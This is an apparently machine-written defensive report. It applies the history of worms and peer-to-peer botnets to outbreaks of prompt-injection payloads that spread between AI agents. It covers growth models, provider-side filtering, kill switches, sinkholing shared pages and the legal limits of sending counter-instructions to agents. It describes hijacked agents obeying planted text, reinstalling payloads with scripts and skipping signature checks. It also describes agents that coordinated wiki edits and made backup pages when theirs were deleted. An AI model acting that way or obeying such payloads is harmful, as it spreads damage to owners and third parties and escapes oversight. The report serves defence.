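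### Code Red and the growth curve

Code Red infected Microsoft web servers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched on 26 June 2001. The first version, in mid-July, spread slowly because every copy attacked the same list of addresses. A version that chose addresses at random appeared on 19 July and infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, according to *Code-Red* by Moore, Shannon and claffy.

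Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, showed that a simple equation describes this growth fairly well. Let *a* be the share of vulnerable computers that the worm has infected, and *K* the number of others that one infected computer can infect per hour at the start. Then

d*a*/d*t* = *K* *a* (1 − *a*)

This is the SIS equation without the term for cleaning. Its solution is the logistic curve,

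*a* = 1/(1 + e^(−*K*(*t* − *T*)))

where *T* is the time at which half the vulnerable computers are infected. The curve starts out exponential, is steepest at *T*, and levels off as it approaches 1.

For Code Red, Staniford and colleagues estimated *K* at 1.8. At that rate, a worm that starts on one of 359,000 vulnerable computers needs about four and a half hours to infect the first 1 percent, but only another two and a half hours to infect half. Most of the time available for a response therefore passes while the outbreak still looks small.

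Several things can slow a worm's spread. As the worm spreads, targets become scarce and more of its attempts reach computers that already have it, which the factor 1 − *a* represents. Congestion lowers *K* when infected computers compete for the same network capacity. Filtering lowers *K* by blocking attempts before they reach their targets. Patching lowers *K* because a randomly chosen address is less likely to belong to a vulnerable computer, and it also reduces the number of computers the worm can infect. Disconnection removes both infected computers and potential targets.

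Code Red's author had programmed it to stop spreading on the 20th of each month, so it stopped at midnight, Universal Time, but by then it had already found most of its targets. Some infected computers were set to the wrong date and kept spreading it. When its next programmed spreading period began on 1 August, it infected about 275,000 computers within a day.

The second outbreak grew more slowly, with a *K* of about 0.7. Staniford and colleagues inferred from this that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable systems between the outbreaks. Moore and colleagues tested a random sample of the originally infected computers every day. The patched share rose by only about 1.5 percent a day in late July, and it increased from 32 to 64 percent only after the worm had returned. These tests are better evidence about patching than the growth rate is, because filters could also have slowed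 the second outbreak.

The number of infected computers rose and fell with office hours, so Moore and colleagues suspect that many were desktop machines whose users didn't know they were running a web server. Those users probably didn't know they were at risk either. Restarting a computer removed the worm from memory, but the computer could be reinfected, as many were on 19 July while their owners were installing the patch. For the same reason, an agent needs its protection in place before it reconnects.

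### Slammer and the limits of filtering

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software on 25 January 2003, six months after Microsoft released a patch. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 in total. The worm was 376 bytes long and fitted into a single network packet, so an infected computer could send out copies without waiting for a reply. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, compared with about 37 minutes for Code Red.

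After about three minutes, Slammer's growth fell below the logistic curve because its copies were using up the available network capacity. Slammer had no destructive payload, but this congestion caused most of the damage, disrupting cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre.

Within an hour, many sites were blocking the type of packet that carried the Slammer worm. Moore and colleagues found that this relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable computer was already infected. Filtering was unusually easy because Slammer used port 1434, a numbered channel that carried little important traffic. If Slammer had used the port for web pages, blocking that port could have done more harm than the worm.

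Agent payloads resemble that harder case because they travel in the emails, documents and messages that agents are supposed to read. Blocking the whole channel would stop the agents' work, so a filter has to recognise the payload itself.

On the other hand, a payload spreads between agents much more slowly than Slammer did. Suppose it starts on one of 40,000 equally vulnerable agents and spreads logistically. If each infected agent infects another every two days, half of them are infected after about three weeks. If each does so every half hour, the interval at which OpenClaw wakes an idle agent by default, half are infected after about five hours. People could respond to the slower outbreak, but for the faster one they would need automatic filters and a provider they can reach at night.

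### Conficker after six years

Conficker appeared in November 2008 and spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had just patched. A later version also used USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords. It turned off Windows updates and common antivirus programs, which made it harder to remove.

In early 2009, a group of companies and researchers took over most of the web addresses that computers infected with the Conficker worm used to get instructions. This largely cut the worm's creators off from those computers, but the computers could still infect others without new instructions. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) found that infections peaked only around the end of 2010, probably because the worm had run out of vulnerable computers. After six years, nearly a million computers were still infected.

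In the median country, the number of infected computers fell by 37 percent a year. At that rate, the number halves in about 18 months and falls to 1 percent of its peak in ten years. Defenders had mostly taken control away from the worm's creators, but removing the infection depended on individual owners, who had little reason to act because the worm no longer did anything they would notice.

Some countries had set up national centres to help owners clean their computers, but Asghari and colleagues found no visible effect on how fast Conficker infections declined. Centres in Germany and the Netherlands said they had passed data about Conficker to internet providers, but the providers may have considered the worm too harmless to justify the cost of contacting customers. If so, they were probably mistaken, because about 15 percent of the internet addresses infected with GameoverZeus, which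 was newer and more dangerous malware, also had Conficker. Matching the addresses day by day gives 6 percent, which is still a large overlap for two rare infections.

A parasitic AI could leave a similar remnant. If defenders closed its command channel, the hijacked agents might look normal but still carry the payload and pass it on. Forgotten agents would be the hardest to clean, but they depend on services that forgotten Windows computers didn't need. They would eventually lose access if their credentials expired and nobody renewed them. They would also stop working when their model was retired, unless the harness switched to a newer one automatically.

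### The WannaCry kill switch

WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017. It used a flaw in Windows file sharing that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, encrypted the files on each computer it infected, and demanded a ransom. Within days, Europol put the total at more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals.

Each copy first tried to contact a long, meaningless web address. If it got an answer, it shut down without encrypting anything or spreading. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, saw the address in the code, found that nobody owned it, and registered it that afternoon for about ten dollars. He meant to count infected computers and learned only afterwards that he had stopped the outbreak. The worm's creators may have included the check to detect analysts' test machines, which often simulate an answer from any address.

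The kill switch couldn't recover files that the worm had already encrypted. It failed on networks where computers couldn't reach the address directly, and it worked only while the address stayed online. Attackers tried to knock it offline. Owners still needed the patch, and Microsoft released one for Windows XP, which it had stopped supporting. In August 2018, a variant of WannaCry halted production at factories of the chipmaker TSMC because some machines still lacked the patch.

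An agent payload might also contain a condition that stops it, such as an instruction to do nothing if a certain page exists. Defenders should test the condition on an isolated host first, since creating the page might instead trigger something harmful. Some hosts might not follow the condition, because models that retell a payload in their own words may drop it. Code Red similarly survived on the few computers set to the wrong date.

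Harness developers could build a more dependable switch themselves. Before each session, the harness could check for a signed notice from its developer and, if the notice reported an outbreak, start the agent without the ability to send messages or edit persistent files. Because the harness would do this before the model read anything, instructions in the payload couldn't prevent it. But anyone who stole the developer's signing key could disable every agent that used the harness.

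### Welchia, the worm that installed patches

In August 2003, a worm called Blaster was spreading through a Windows flaw. About a week later, somebody tried to end the outbreak by releasing a second worm, Welchia. It entered a computer through the same flaw, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer and searched for others to infect. Its author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

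Welchia did a lot of damage anyway. It sent so many messages in search of new computers that it clogged networks, disrupting check-in at Air Canada and an internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. It also restarted computers without warning and installed a patch that their owners hadn't tested. Nobody could recall it when these problems appeared.

In 1982, John Shoch and Jon Hupp of Xerox wrote worms for harmless jobs such as posting announcements. Moore and colleagues report that researchers stopped using worms as tools after realising how serious a malfunction could be.

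A self-spreading cure for agents would be harder to control than Welchia because, unlike Welchia's code, it could change from copy to copy. Each host's owner would also pay for the agent to read the cure and pass it on.

### What a model provider can do

In 2001, Microsoft published a patch for Code Red but had to wait for hundreds of thousands of owners to install it. A company that hosts a model for other people's agents has much more direct control. The harness sends the agent's context to the provider with every request, so the provider receives any payload in a persistent file.

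The provider can therefore search incoming requests for the payload, block the ones that contain it, and warn the owners of the accounts they came from. It can also add a warning to the model's instructions or send the requests to a more resistant model. These changes take effect at the next request, without any action by the owner. They can stop the host from acting on the payload, but the owner still has to clean the host.

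How much this helps depends on the provider's share of the agents. Suppose R is 2.5 and the provider's filter prevents 90 percent of infections among its customers' agents. If it serves 60 percent of all agents, R falls to

2.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9) = 1.15

and the payload still spreads. If providers that together serve 80 percent of agents all use the filter, R falls to 0.7. Providers would therefore need a way to share a payload with their competitors within hours.

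No provider appears to have blocked requests to end a large outbreak of hijacked agents. The closest precedent is the German wiki, where OpenAI presumably ended the edits by stopping its agents. But OpenAI ran those agents itself, whereas a provider that blocks requests interrupts its customers' work. Even with Cohen and colleagues' filter, which has a 1.5 percent false-alarm rate, a large provider would block many legitimate requests.

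The concentration that makes this remedy fast also makes the outbreak more dangerous. If most agents run on one model, a payload that works on one agent will probably work on many others, just as Slammer worked on every unpatched copy of the same database software. More variety among models would slow the spread, but defenders would have to coordinate more providers.

### Where the remedy fails

No provider can filter requests to a model that people run on their own computers. Many companies publish the weights of their models, and they can't change a copy once somebody has downloaded it. In the document-sharing simulations, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B was among the most widely infected. If the large providers acted quickly, the infection could persist mainly among self-hosted agents, whose owners would have to update them one by one.

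Experience with Code Red suggests this would be slow and uneven. By 14 August 2001, owners had patched about 66 percent of the infected computers in the United Kingdom but only 13 percent of those in China. Moore and colleagues found a similar gap between English-speaking and other countries generally, and call for communicating threats better to non-English-speaking countries. Warnings about an agent payload would have to be in the languages owners read, which may not be the language of the payload.

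Filters also work less well on text than on code. Slammer's packets were easy to recognise, but an attacker can reword a payload, as Måløy did to get past one of Microsoft's fixes for Copilot. A provider would have to keep updating its filter during the outbreak, and broader filters would block more legitimate requests.

The most important difference from computer worms is that no patch fixes prompt injection for good. Microsoft's patch closed the hole that Code Red used, so the worm could not infect a patched computer. Training a model against a payload only makes the model less likely to obey it. If a payload still infected a new model in 3.77 percent of contacts, the success rate OpenAI measured for indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, it could spread wherever infected agents had more than about 27 contacts each. Model updates therefore need to be combined with limits on what agents can send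 and which files they can change.

### The first hour, day and month

In 1988, users didn't know whom to tell about the worm, and some sites received conflicting advice about fixes. GAO recommended a central point of contact for internet security, and agencies set up emergency response centres after the outbreak. Operators of agents should find out in advance how to reach their model provider, the developer of their harness and their national response centre, and how to check that a fix really comes from them.

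| Time | Action | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| First hour | Let automatic filters block suspicious messages before anyone has fully analysed the payload | Slammer had infected nearly all its targets before people began filtering |
| First hour | Stop agents from exchanging messages and documents, but keep a separate channel open for people | Sites that disconnected during the Morris outbreak missed news of the fixes |
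| First hour | Save the payload and the files of an infected host | Berkeley and MIT worked out their fixes from captured copies of the Morris worm |
| First day | Send the payload to model providers, so that they can block it and warn affected customers | Some internet providers blocked Code Red's traffic and notified customers who were spreading it |
| First day | Look for a condition that stops the payload, and test it in isolation | Hutchins stopped WannaCry by registering one address |
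| First day | Publish every known route of infection, even those without a fix | Computers with only the mail fix caught the Morris worm again |
| First day | Reject any cure that spreads by itself | Welchia disrupted the networks it was meant to protect |
| First month | Clean and protect each agent before reconnecting it | Computers caught Code Red while their owners were installing the patch |
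| First month | Keep filters on and watch for a second wave | Code Red returned after 12 days |
| First month | Contact the remaining owners, and let the credentials of unclaimed agents expire | Conficker was still on nearly a million computers after six years |

The operator also needs a reliable count of infected agents to tell whether these measures are working. In the first half of August 2001, Moore and colleagues saw two million internet addresses spreading Code Red, but at most 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Much of the gap arose because the same computer could appear under several addresses. An operator who counted sessions could overcount in a similar way, since one infected agent may start dozens in a day. Counting infected installations avoids this, and the cleanup isn't finished until that count reaches zero, even if new infections stopped weeks earlier.

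## Taking down a network that has no central server

Defenders could cut off Conficker's creators because infected computers looked for orders at web addresses that others could take over. A botnet, a set of hijacked computers under common control, can also work without such addresses if its computers pass orders to one another. Defenders have fought botnets of this kind for about 20 years, with mixed results. Hijacked agents could also pass orders to one another through messages, shared pages or code repositories.

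### How commands travel from bot to bot

In an ordinary botnet, the infected computers, or bots, fetch commands from a central server, so seizing that server cuts off their commands. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each bot keeps a peer list of some other bots' addresses, regularly checks those bots for anything new, and passes on what it gets. The operator can send a command to a few bots and wait for it to reach the rest. Police who seize one of these computers remove only one entry from other bots' lists.

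Since anyone can join such a network, operators usually sign their commands. The operator keeps a private key that makes signatures, and every bot has a matching public key that can only check them. Defenders can extract the public key from a captured bot, but they can't use it to forge commands.

*SoK* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013) compared the known peer-to-peer botnets and tested attacks on those still running. All of them had two weaknesses. Bots have to cooperate with other bots, and they can't verify that a peer is genuine without a central authority to vouch for it. Signatures therefore protect the commands but leave the peer lists open to manipulation.

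### False peers and sinkholes

Defenders start by mapping the network. A crawler requests peer lists from a few known bots, then repeats this with the bots on those lists. But most bots are behind routers or firewalls that block incoming connections, so a crawler can't reach them. Defenders can also find bots by inserting a sensor, a false peer that waits for bots to contact it. In the larger of two networks running the Sality malware, Rossow and colleagues found about 22,000 internet addresses in a day by crawling and 912,000 with a sensor.

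Sinkholing goes further by replacing every entry in the bots' peer lists with the defenders' own machines, called sinkholes. Defenders must also keep the bots from using any backup channel. They could instead just cut the links between bots, but Rossow and colleagues prefer sinkholes because these record which computers are infected, so that somebody can warn the owners.

| Botnet | Signed commands | Replacing entries in peer lists | Backup channel | Resistance in 2012 |
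|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | No | Any entry | None | Low, and defenders could issue commands |
| Miner | No | Impossible, defenders could only add entries | Central servers | Bots could not be isolated, but commands were open to forgery |
| Kelihos | Yes | The whole list at once | A web address pointing to changing bots | Low |
| ZeroAccess | Yes | Easy, because the newest entries win | None | Low, but defenders had to keep repeating the attack |
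| Gameover Zeus | Yes | Up to ten entries per message | 1,000 new web addresses a week | High |
| Sality | Yes | Only peers with a poor record | None | Very high |

Sality's bots gave each peer a score, which rose with every correct reply and fell with every wrong one. The researchers earned high scores for their sinkholes by following the protocol exactly, but had no general way to remove genuine peers that also scored highly.

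A botnet's resistance to takedown doesn't fully explain how long it lasts. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived botnets, although its design made sinkholing fairly easy. The security company Symantec later removed half a million of its bots this way, according to Neville's *Working Together* (2015). Kelihos was hard to keep offline. Bambenek's *Takedowns Case studies and what we all could be doing better* counts about four takedown attempts, one of them live on stage at a conference, and reports that none lasted more than days.

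### Gameover Zeus and Operation Tovar

Gameover Zeus stole bank logins, which its operators used to transfer victims' money abroad. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware*, the losses exceeded $100 million. Earlier versions of Zeus had relied on central servers, which defenders routinely tracked and blocked. The operators switched to a peer-to-peer design in September 2011.

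The department cites an estimate of 500,000 to 1 million infected computers. Rossow and colleagues' sensor counted about 140,000 distinct bots in one day in November 2012, and *Anatomy of a Massive P2P Botnet Takedown* (Andriesse, 2018) gives a total of 200,000. A daily count misses computers that are switched off, which may explain part of the gap.

Ordinary bots exchanged peer lists and software updates. Some also acted as proxies, relaying stolen data and commands between the other bots and the operators' hidden servers. If a bot lost contact with its peers, it generated that week's 1,000 web addresses from a formula and tried them. The operators only had to register one of these addresses to regain control.

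Researchers began overwriting the peer lists on 27 April 2012. On 10 May the operators flooded the sinkholes with traffic and sent the bots an update that blocked the sinkholes' addresses. The researchers kept contact with about 20 percent of the bots, mainly ones they had isolated so completely that the update never reached them.

In a later attack, the defenders replaced a few entries in each bot's peer list and made the rest invalid, which was harder to notice. They sinkholed about 97 percent of the bots. But the bots could still reach the operators through the proxies, and the backup addresses let the network recover. The operators then programmed each bot to block any address that contacted it too often. Andriesse points out that defenders could exploit this by sending a bot many messages that appeared to come from a genuine peer until the bot blocked that peer.

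Operation Tovar, which began on 30 May 2014, attacked every layer at once. Sandee, Werner and Peterson (2015), in *Gameover Zeus*, describe the parts:

1. The researchers filled the peer lists with sinkholes, so that bots could no longer pass updates to one another.
2. They did the same to the bots' lists of proxies. A bot changed proxies only when its current one stopped responding, so internet providers had to block the genuine ones.
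3. They calculated the backup addresses in advance and pointed them to a server of their own. Some of the registries that manage such addresses volunteered to help, and others required a court order.

A US court authorised the substitute servers and ordered internet providers to block the backup addresses ending in .ru. Police forces from 11 other countries and Europol's cybercrime centre took part. The security companies Dell SecureWorks and CrowdStrike provided technical help, and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, ran infrastructure and collected data to warn victims. One participant told Krebs on Security (2014) that he was surprised the operators didn't fight back.

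In July, the US Department of Justice reported that all or nearly all active bots were communicating only with the substitute server (*Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*). The number of infected computers had fallen by 31 percent in about six weeks. At that rate it would halve in about 11 weeks, compared with 18 months for Conficker. Publicity and warnings from internet providers probably helped. In the United Kingdom, the number of addresses contacting the sinkhole fell by two-thirds, according to the National Crime Agency (2014).

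The operation didn't remove the malware remotely, so owners still had to clean their own machines. The US charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, as the botnet's administrator but couldn't arrest him. A rebuilt version without the peer-to-peer layer appeared that July and stayed much smaller. Andriesse concludes that attacks on isolated parts of a botnet don't work, and that lasting success requires a coordinated effort that includes arrests. But the original network stayed down while its alleged leader remained free, so an arrest may not always be necessary.

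### Storm and Mozi

Storm, which appeared in 2007, is the clearest case of a botnet without signed commands. Its bots used the current time to work out which entries to look up in a file-sharing network, and those entries gave the command server's location. Researchers showed they could keep the bots from finding the server by inserting false peers at the right places in the network. In 2008 another group showed that anybody could make Storm's bots run any program, including one that removed Storm, though nobody appears to have used this for a mass cleanup.

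Mozi, a peer-to-peer botnet of home routers, cameras and similar devices, signed its commands. It had infected more than 1.5 million devices since 2019, according to The Record. Its activity collapsed in India on August 8, 2023, and in China on August 16. Researchers at the security company ESET later reported on their site WeLiveSecurity that the cause was an update somebody had sent to the bots. The update was signed with the correct private key and replaced Mozi with a version that couldn't use the network.

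ESET suspects that Mozi was shut down by either its creators or Chinese police who forced the creators to cooperate. China had arrested the creators in 2021. Mozi had no central server to seize, but anyone who held its secret key could shut down the whole network.

### Emotet and Qakbot had servers

Police have also removed malware from victims' computers, but in the two best-known cases they first took over central servers. One of these was Emotet, which had infected about 1.6 million computers in the nine months before January 2021, when police in several countries seized control of its servers. They used Emotet's update system to send the infected computers a replacement file, which cut them off from the criminals and removed Emotet that April. Emotet's operators rebuilt it within the year.

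In August 2023, the FBI took over servers that controlled Qakbot and identified more than 700,000 infected computers. Under court warrants, it redirected the infected computers to its own servers, which sent them a program to uninstall Qakbot. The US also seized about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. Qakbot relayed traffic through some of its victims' computers, but it still had servers above them in the control hierarchy. Small campaigns using a new version of Qakbot appeared that December.

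Neither removal would have worked the same way against Sality, which had no central servers. The police also left any other malware on the computers, so the owners still had to clean them.

### The peer list of a hijacked agent

A hijacked agent's peer list is any information it can use to find other hijacked agents, such as the names of agents or channels in a persistent file, links on a shared page, or a repository named in the payload. The messages on the German wiki that named a backup page worked like the backup addresses of Gameover Zeus.

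The model may also be a backup channel. Agents that run the same model could choose the same meeting place without any list, which is one explanation for how OpenAI's agents found the wiki. Defenders calculated Gameover Zeus's addresses by running its formula. Defenders against hijacked agents could prompt the same model many times to choose a place to leave a message, then watch the places it chooses most often. This would be less exact, since the answers would vary with the context.

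A defender could map the network by letting the payload infect a decoy, an isolated agent with fake credentials. The decoy would receive the same orders and links as other hosts and record who contacted it. The defender could also crawl the network by following links from a known page, but this would miss agents that read the page without writing on it. The site's operator can see those readers in the access logs.

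If defenders control a shared page, they should usually replace its contents rather than delete it. Rossow and colleagues found that Kelihos bots did not switch to their backup channel as long as the sinkholes kept answering. A page that lists no new tasks gives the hosts no obvious reason to look elsewhere, whereas deleting pages on the wiki led the agents to make backups. Defenders would have to change all the known pages at the same time and prevent the hosts from changing them back, which requires the site's cooperation. Agents may also be harder to fool than bots, because a language model can notice that a page has stopped making sense.

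Defenders can also make stolen information less useful. Rossow and colleagues suggest feeding a banking botnet large amounts of false data. Owners of AI agents could similarly leave fake credentials where a hijacked agent would find them. If nine out of ten credentials that a parasitic AI collected were fake, it would have to try about ten to find one that worked, and each fake it tried could raise an alarm.

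### Whether hosts would obey a defender

A hijacked agent has already obeyed text from a stranger, so it might also obey text from a defender. In the mind-virus study, a few infected agents abandoned the payload after a partner persuaded them to.

Nobody appears to have measured how often infected agents obey an order to stop. In the AgentWorm tests, agents often followed the payload's concrete steps despite a written warning, so a defender's message would probably need to name the file and the lines to remove. The host would also have to notice the message, and the payload might include an instruction to ignore such messages. Sending the message again may not help much, because a host that has refused once will probably refuse again. Even if the host obeyed, any scripts it had installed to restore the payload could undo the cleanup.

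Signed commands would make a defender's job harder, but less so than in a botnet. A language model can't reliably check a signature by reading it, so the host would have to run a program to check it. If that program checks every command before the model sees it, a defender can't forge one. But if the model decides whether to run the program, it may skip the check, as at least one agent did in the Hugging Face attack.

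The signature also covers only messages that arrive through the command channel. A Gameover Zeus bot ignored everything except messages in its own protocol, but a hijacked agent still reads its owner's requests, its email and the web, so a defender could reach it through any of these. A payload that made the agent ignore all of them would make it useless to its owner, who would notice.

A parasitic AI also needs each host to have an exact copy of its public key, because one wrong character makes every genuine command look forged. If models copy the key correctly 95 percent of the time, only about 60 percent of keys are still correct after ten successive copies (0.95¹⁰). The AI could avoid these errors by having ordinary software copy the key.

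The private key is harder to protect. A parasitic AI has no computer of its own, so it has to store the key on a host or in an online account. The host's owner might find it, and if the key enters the model's context, the model provider receives it too. Anyone who gets the key can sign a command that shuts the network down, as somebody did to Mozi.

Even without the key, defenders may be able to reuse old commands. Gameover Zeus's commands contained nothing that would let a bot recognize a repeat, so Rossow and colleagues list it among the botnets that would accept a genuine command a second time. If a rogue AI's commands had the same flaw and it had once ordered its agents to pause, defenders could repost that order.

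### Sending instructions to other people's agents

The least intrusive measure is to answer a request that an infected machine makes on its own. In Operation Tovar, the court let the FBI record the internet addresses of computers that contacted the substitute servers and share those addresses to help victims. The US Department of Justice said that officers never looked at the contents of victims' computers or communications. Changing something on a victim's machine is much more intrusive. Rossow and colleagues wrote in 2013 that people in their field considered remote disinfection unethical because it could damage the machines.

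US law generally forbids accessing somebody's computer without authorisation, even to repair it, but makes an exception for lawfully authorised police work. Since December 2016, a federal rule has allowed one judge to issue a warrant for remote searches of hacked computers in many districts, and the Justice Department has used such warrants to remove malware. These warrants don't determine what is lawful on computers in other countries, which often have similar bans.

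It is unclear how these laws apply to text that an agent reads, and no court appears to have decided the question. Posting a public request for hijacked agents to stop resembles ordinary publishing, but a message written to make an agent delete files is itself a prompt injection, and a court might treat it as unauthorised access.

The case for sending such instructions is that owners act slowly. Six weeks after Operation Tovar began, 69 percent of the infected computers were still infected, despite the publicity. In the meantime, a hijacked agent can harm people who have no say in how its owner runs it, and most owners would presumably want somebody to stop the agent.

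The main objection is that nobody can test the instruction on every agent. A botnet uninstaller is a fixed program, but each agent would interpret the instruction in its own context. An agent told to remove everything suspicious from its memory might also delete months of its owner's notes. If the instruction caused damage on only 0.5 percent of 200,000 agents, it would harm 1,000 owners. Even Mozi's signed update turned off remote login on some people's devices as a side effect.

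Attackers could also easily imitate such messages to deliver their payloads, and would do so if agents learned to accept emergency instructions from strangers. Some people object to official intrusion even when it is meant to help. Dutch police who took over the Bredolab botnet in 2010 received a Big Brother Award, a mock prize for violating privacy.

These objections are strongest against instructions that edit an agent's files. An instruction to stop sending messages and alert the owner would do less damage if it went wrong, and it would leave the evidence in place. Before sending it, defenders should still get a court's approval and platforms' cooperation, and test it on isolated copies of the common models and harnesses. Volunteers acting alone would have neither the legal protection nor a reliable way to correct a mistake.

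### The remaining central points

A peer-to-peer botnet can keep running on its victims' computers with little outside help. Most hijacked agents need a model provider for every step, so a network of them can have no central server and still depend on a few companies. A provider can block the agents under its agreement with the customer, without having to send anything to the customer's machine.

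The operator of a chat platform, wiki or code host where the agents meet can also freeze an infected page, restrict new accounts and tell defenders who has read what. Having the operator remove particular pages is usually safer than seizing the whole site, because such a platform has many legitimate users. In 2014 Microsoft took over web addresses belonging to No-IP, a service that criminals were using, and cut off large numbers of ordinary customers. Bambenek criticises the operation for apparently not assessing the collateral damage, and for trying to run somebody else's infrastructure without the ability to manage it.

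Blocking payments is probably less useful against a parasitic AI than it was against Gameover Zeus, because the owners of the hijacked agents already pay for the AI's computing. It is more useful if the AI commits fraud or rents servers, since the AI then needs accounts that banks, cryptocurrency exchanges or hosting companies can freeze. A hosting company can also preserve a rented server as evidence, and the server may contain a controller's notes and keys.

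Each of these companies sees only part of the network. Closing one channel or blocking one provider's agents would probably repeat the failures of 2012, when Gameover Zeus recovered through whatever the researchers had left untouched. Defenders would do better to quietly identify the channels and backups, then act on all of them together at a time agreed with the platforms and providers. The agents keep spreading the payload while defenders prepare, so waiting is easiest to justify when the outbreak is growing slowly and the agents aren't yet doing serious harm.

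## Who bears the cost of insecure agents

In nearly every outbreak described so far, owners were slow to patch or clean their computers. Many didn't know they had a problem, but even a well-informed owner may have little reason to act, because an infected machine often does most of its damage to other people. Economists call this a negative externality, a harm that one person's choice imposes on others without their consent or compensation. A factory that pollutes a river is the textbook case. The owner of a hijacked agent may lose files or pay a higher bill for the model, but the rest of the damage falls on other people, including the owners of the agents it infects.

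### A $50 precaution

Suppose that hardening an agent, for instance by setting up a sandbox and separate credentials, costs its owner $50 in time and money. Without it, the agent has a 2 percent chance of an infection that would cost the owner $1,000. An infected agent also leads, on average, to three further infections that cost other owners $1,000 each. If hardening prevents all of this, the expected savings are

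owner: 0.02 × $1,000 = $20

everyone: 0.02 × ($1,000 + 3 × $1,000) = $80

The owner declines the precaution because it would cost $50 and save them only $20, even though society as a whole would gain $30 from it.

The example works without a large epidemic, because at an R of 0.75 each new arrival still leads to three further infections on average. Hardening one more agent does less for others as the population approaches herd immunity, which tempts each owner to rely on everyone else's precautions. Some precautions also aren't worth taking. If hardening cost $100, it would be a waste for society as well as for the owner.

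### Mirai and the default passwords

The Mirai botnet of 2016 consisted mostly of network cameras, video recorders and home routers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) reconstructed its history from its published source code, internet traffic and attack records. An infected device contacted random internet addresses and tried ten logins from a list of 62 on any device that answered. Many of the 62 used a manufacturer's default password, such as "admin" or "123456". If one worked, the infected device reported it to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai.

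This simple method infected almost 65,000 devices in the first 20 hours. The botnet then settled at 200,000 to 300,000 devices and briefly reached 600,000 in late November, after a new variant began exploiting a flaw in home routers.

Mirai's operators used the devices to flood other people's servers with traffic. Antonakakis and colleagues counted 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets in five months. The largest attack on the journalist Brian Krebs's website reached 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average attack on his site since 2012. In October, attacks on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. The attackers were probably aiming at gaming servers that used Dyn, so most of the people affected had no connection to the intended target.

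The devices' owners had little chance of noticing. If 200,000 devices had shared the attack on Krebs equally, each would have sent about 3 megabits per second, less than a high-definition video stream uses. Mirai also deleted its own program file and disguised the name of its running process. One internet provider later warned infected customers and said they had probably not noticed anything.

The harm also crossed borders. About 41 percent of the infected devices were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, while half of the targets were in the United States. Manufacturers had saved money by giving every device the same password, and had already sold the devices when the attacks began.

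### Putting infected customers in quarantine

By the end of February 2017, Mirai had shrunk to about 100,000 devices. Deutsche Telekom had quickly patched its customers' routers through automatic updates. Infections on Telefónica Colombia's network, which had the most, fell by 98.5 percent. Antonakakis and colleagues suspect that some network operators had intervened, but they can't determine the cause of the fall from their data.

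*Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) gives better evidence, from a randomised trial at a European internet provider with several million customers. Between November 2017 and April 2018, the researchers randomly assigned customers with a Mirai infection to one of three groups. The provider quarantined the first group's internet connections, emailed the second group and left the third alone for 14 days.

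Customers in quarantine could reach only 41 approved sites, including online banking, webmail and antivirus tools. If they tried to visit any other site, they saw a page about the infection and how to remove it. They could leave quarantine by filling in a form about what they had done, but the provider withdrew this option from customers it quarantined repeatedly within 30 days.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
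|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |

Email made no detectable difference. Quarantine cut the share of customers still infected from 26 to 8 percent (about 11 customers versus 3). The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the numbers are so small.

Restarts partly explain the high figure for customers who received no notice. Mirai usually ran only in memory, so restarting a device removed it. But the device was still vulnerable, and most of those that the researchers infected and restarted in their laboratory were infected again within an hour. Of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, however, only five had another infection in the following five months. Çetin and colleagues couldn't explain the difference from the laboratory result.

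Quarantine worked even though many customers misunderstood the problem. About a third said they had run a virus scanner on their PC, which does nothing for an infected camera. But around 40 percent also unplugged a device, compared with 7.5 percent of those who got only an email.

Quarantine was also expensive for the provider. About half of the quarantined customers called the help desk, compared with three of the 40 who received an email. In interviews, 22 percent of customers said they were satisfied with how the provider handled the problem, while 12 percent were dissatisfied or angry, some because they ran small businesses from home and had lost income. The provider therefore faces its own externality, since it pays for the help desk and risks losing customers while most of the benefit goes to people outside its network. Çetin and colleagues report that only a fraction of providers use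 quarantine. This provider didn't quarantine business customers or customers of its cheaper brand.

### Counting exposed agents

Owners of AI agents also leave them open to attack. Owners of OpenClaw agents direct them through a control page. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports a scan that found 21,639 of these pages reachable by anyone on the internet on 31 January 2026, up from around 1,000 less than a week earlier. Most still required an access token, so reaching a page was usually not enough to take over the agent.

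Later counts are much higher but don't agree. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 February that the security company SecurityScorecard had found more than 40,000 exposed installations. Three days later, Constantinescu (2026), in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*, put the number above 135,000. For late March, *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of more than 500,000, over 15,000 of them directly exploitable, while longform.social gives a Censys figure of 63,070 for 31 March. Differences this large must come mostly from what each group counted, so the numbers don't show how fast exposure grew.

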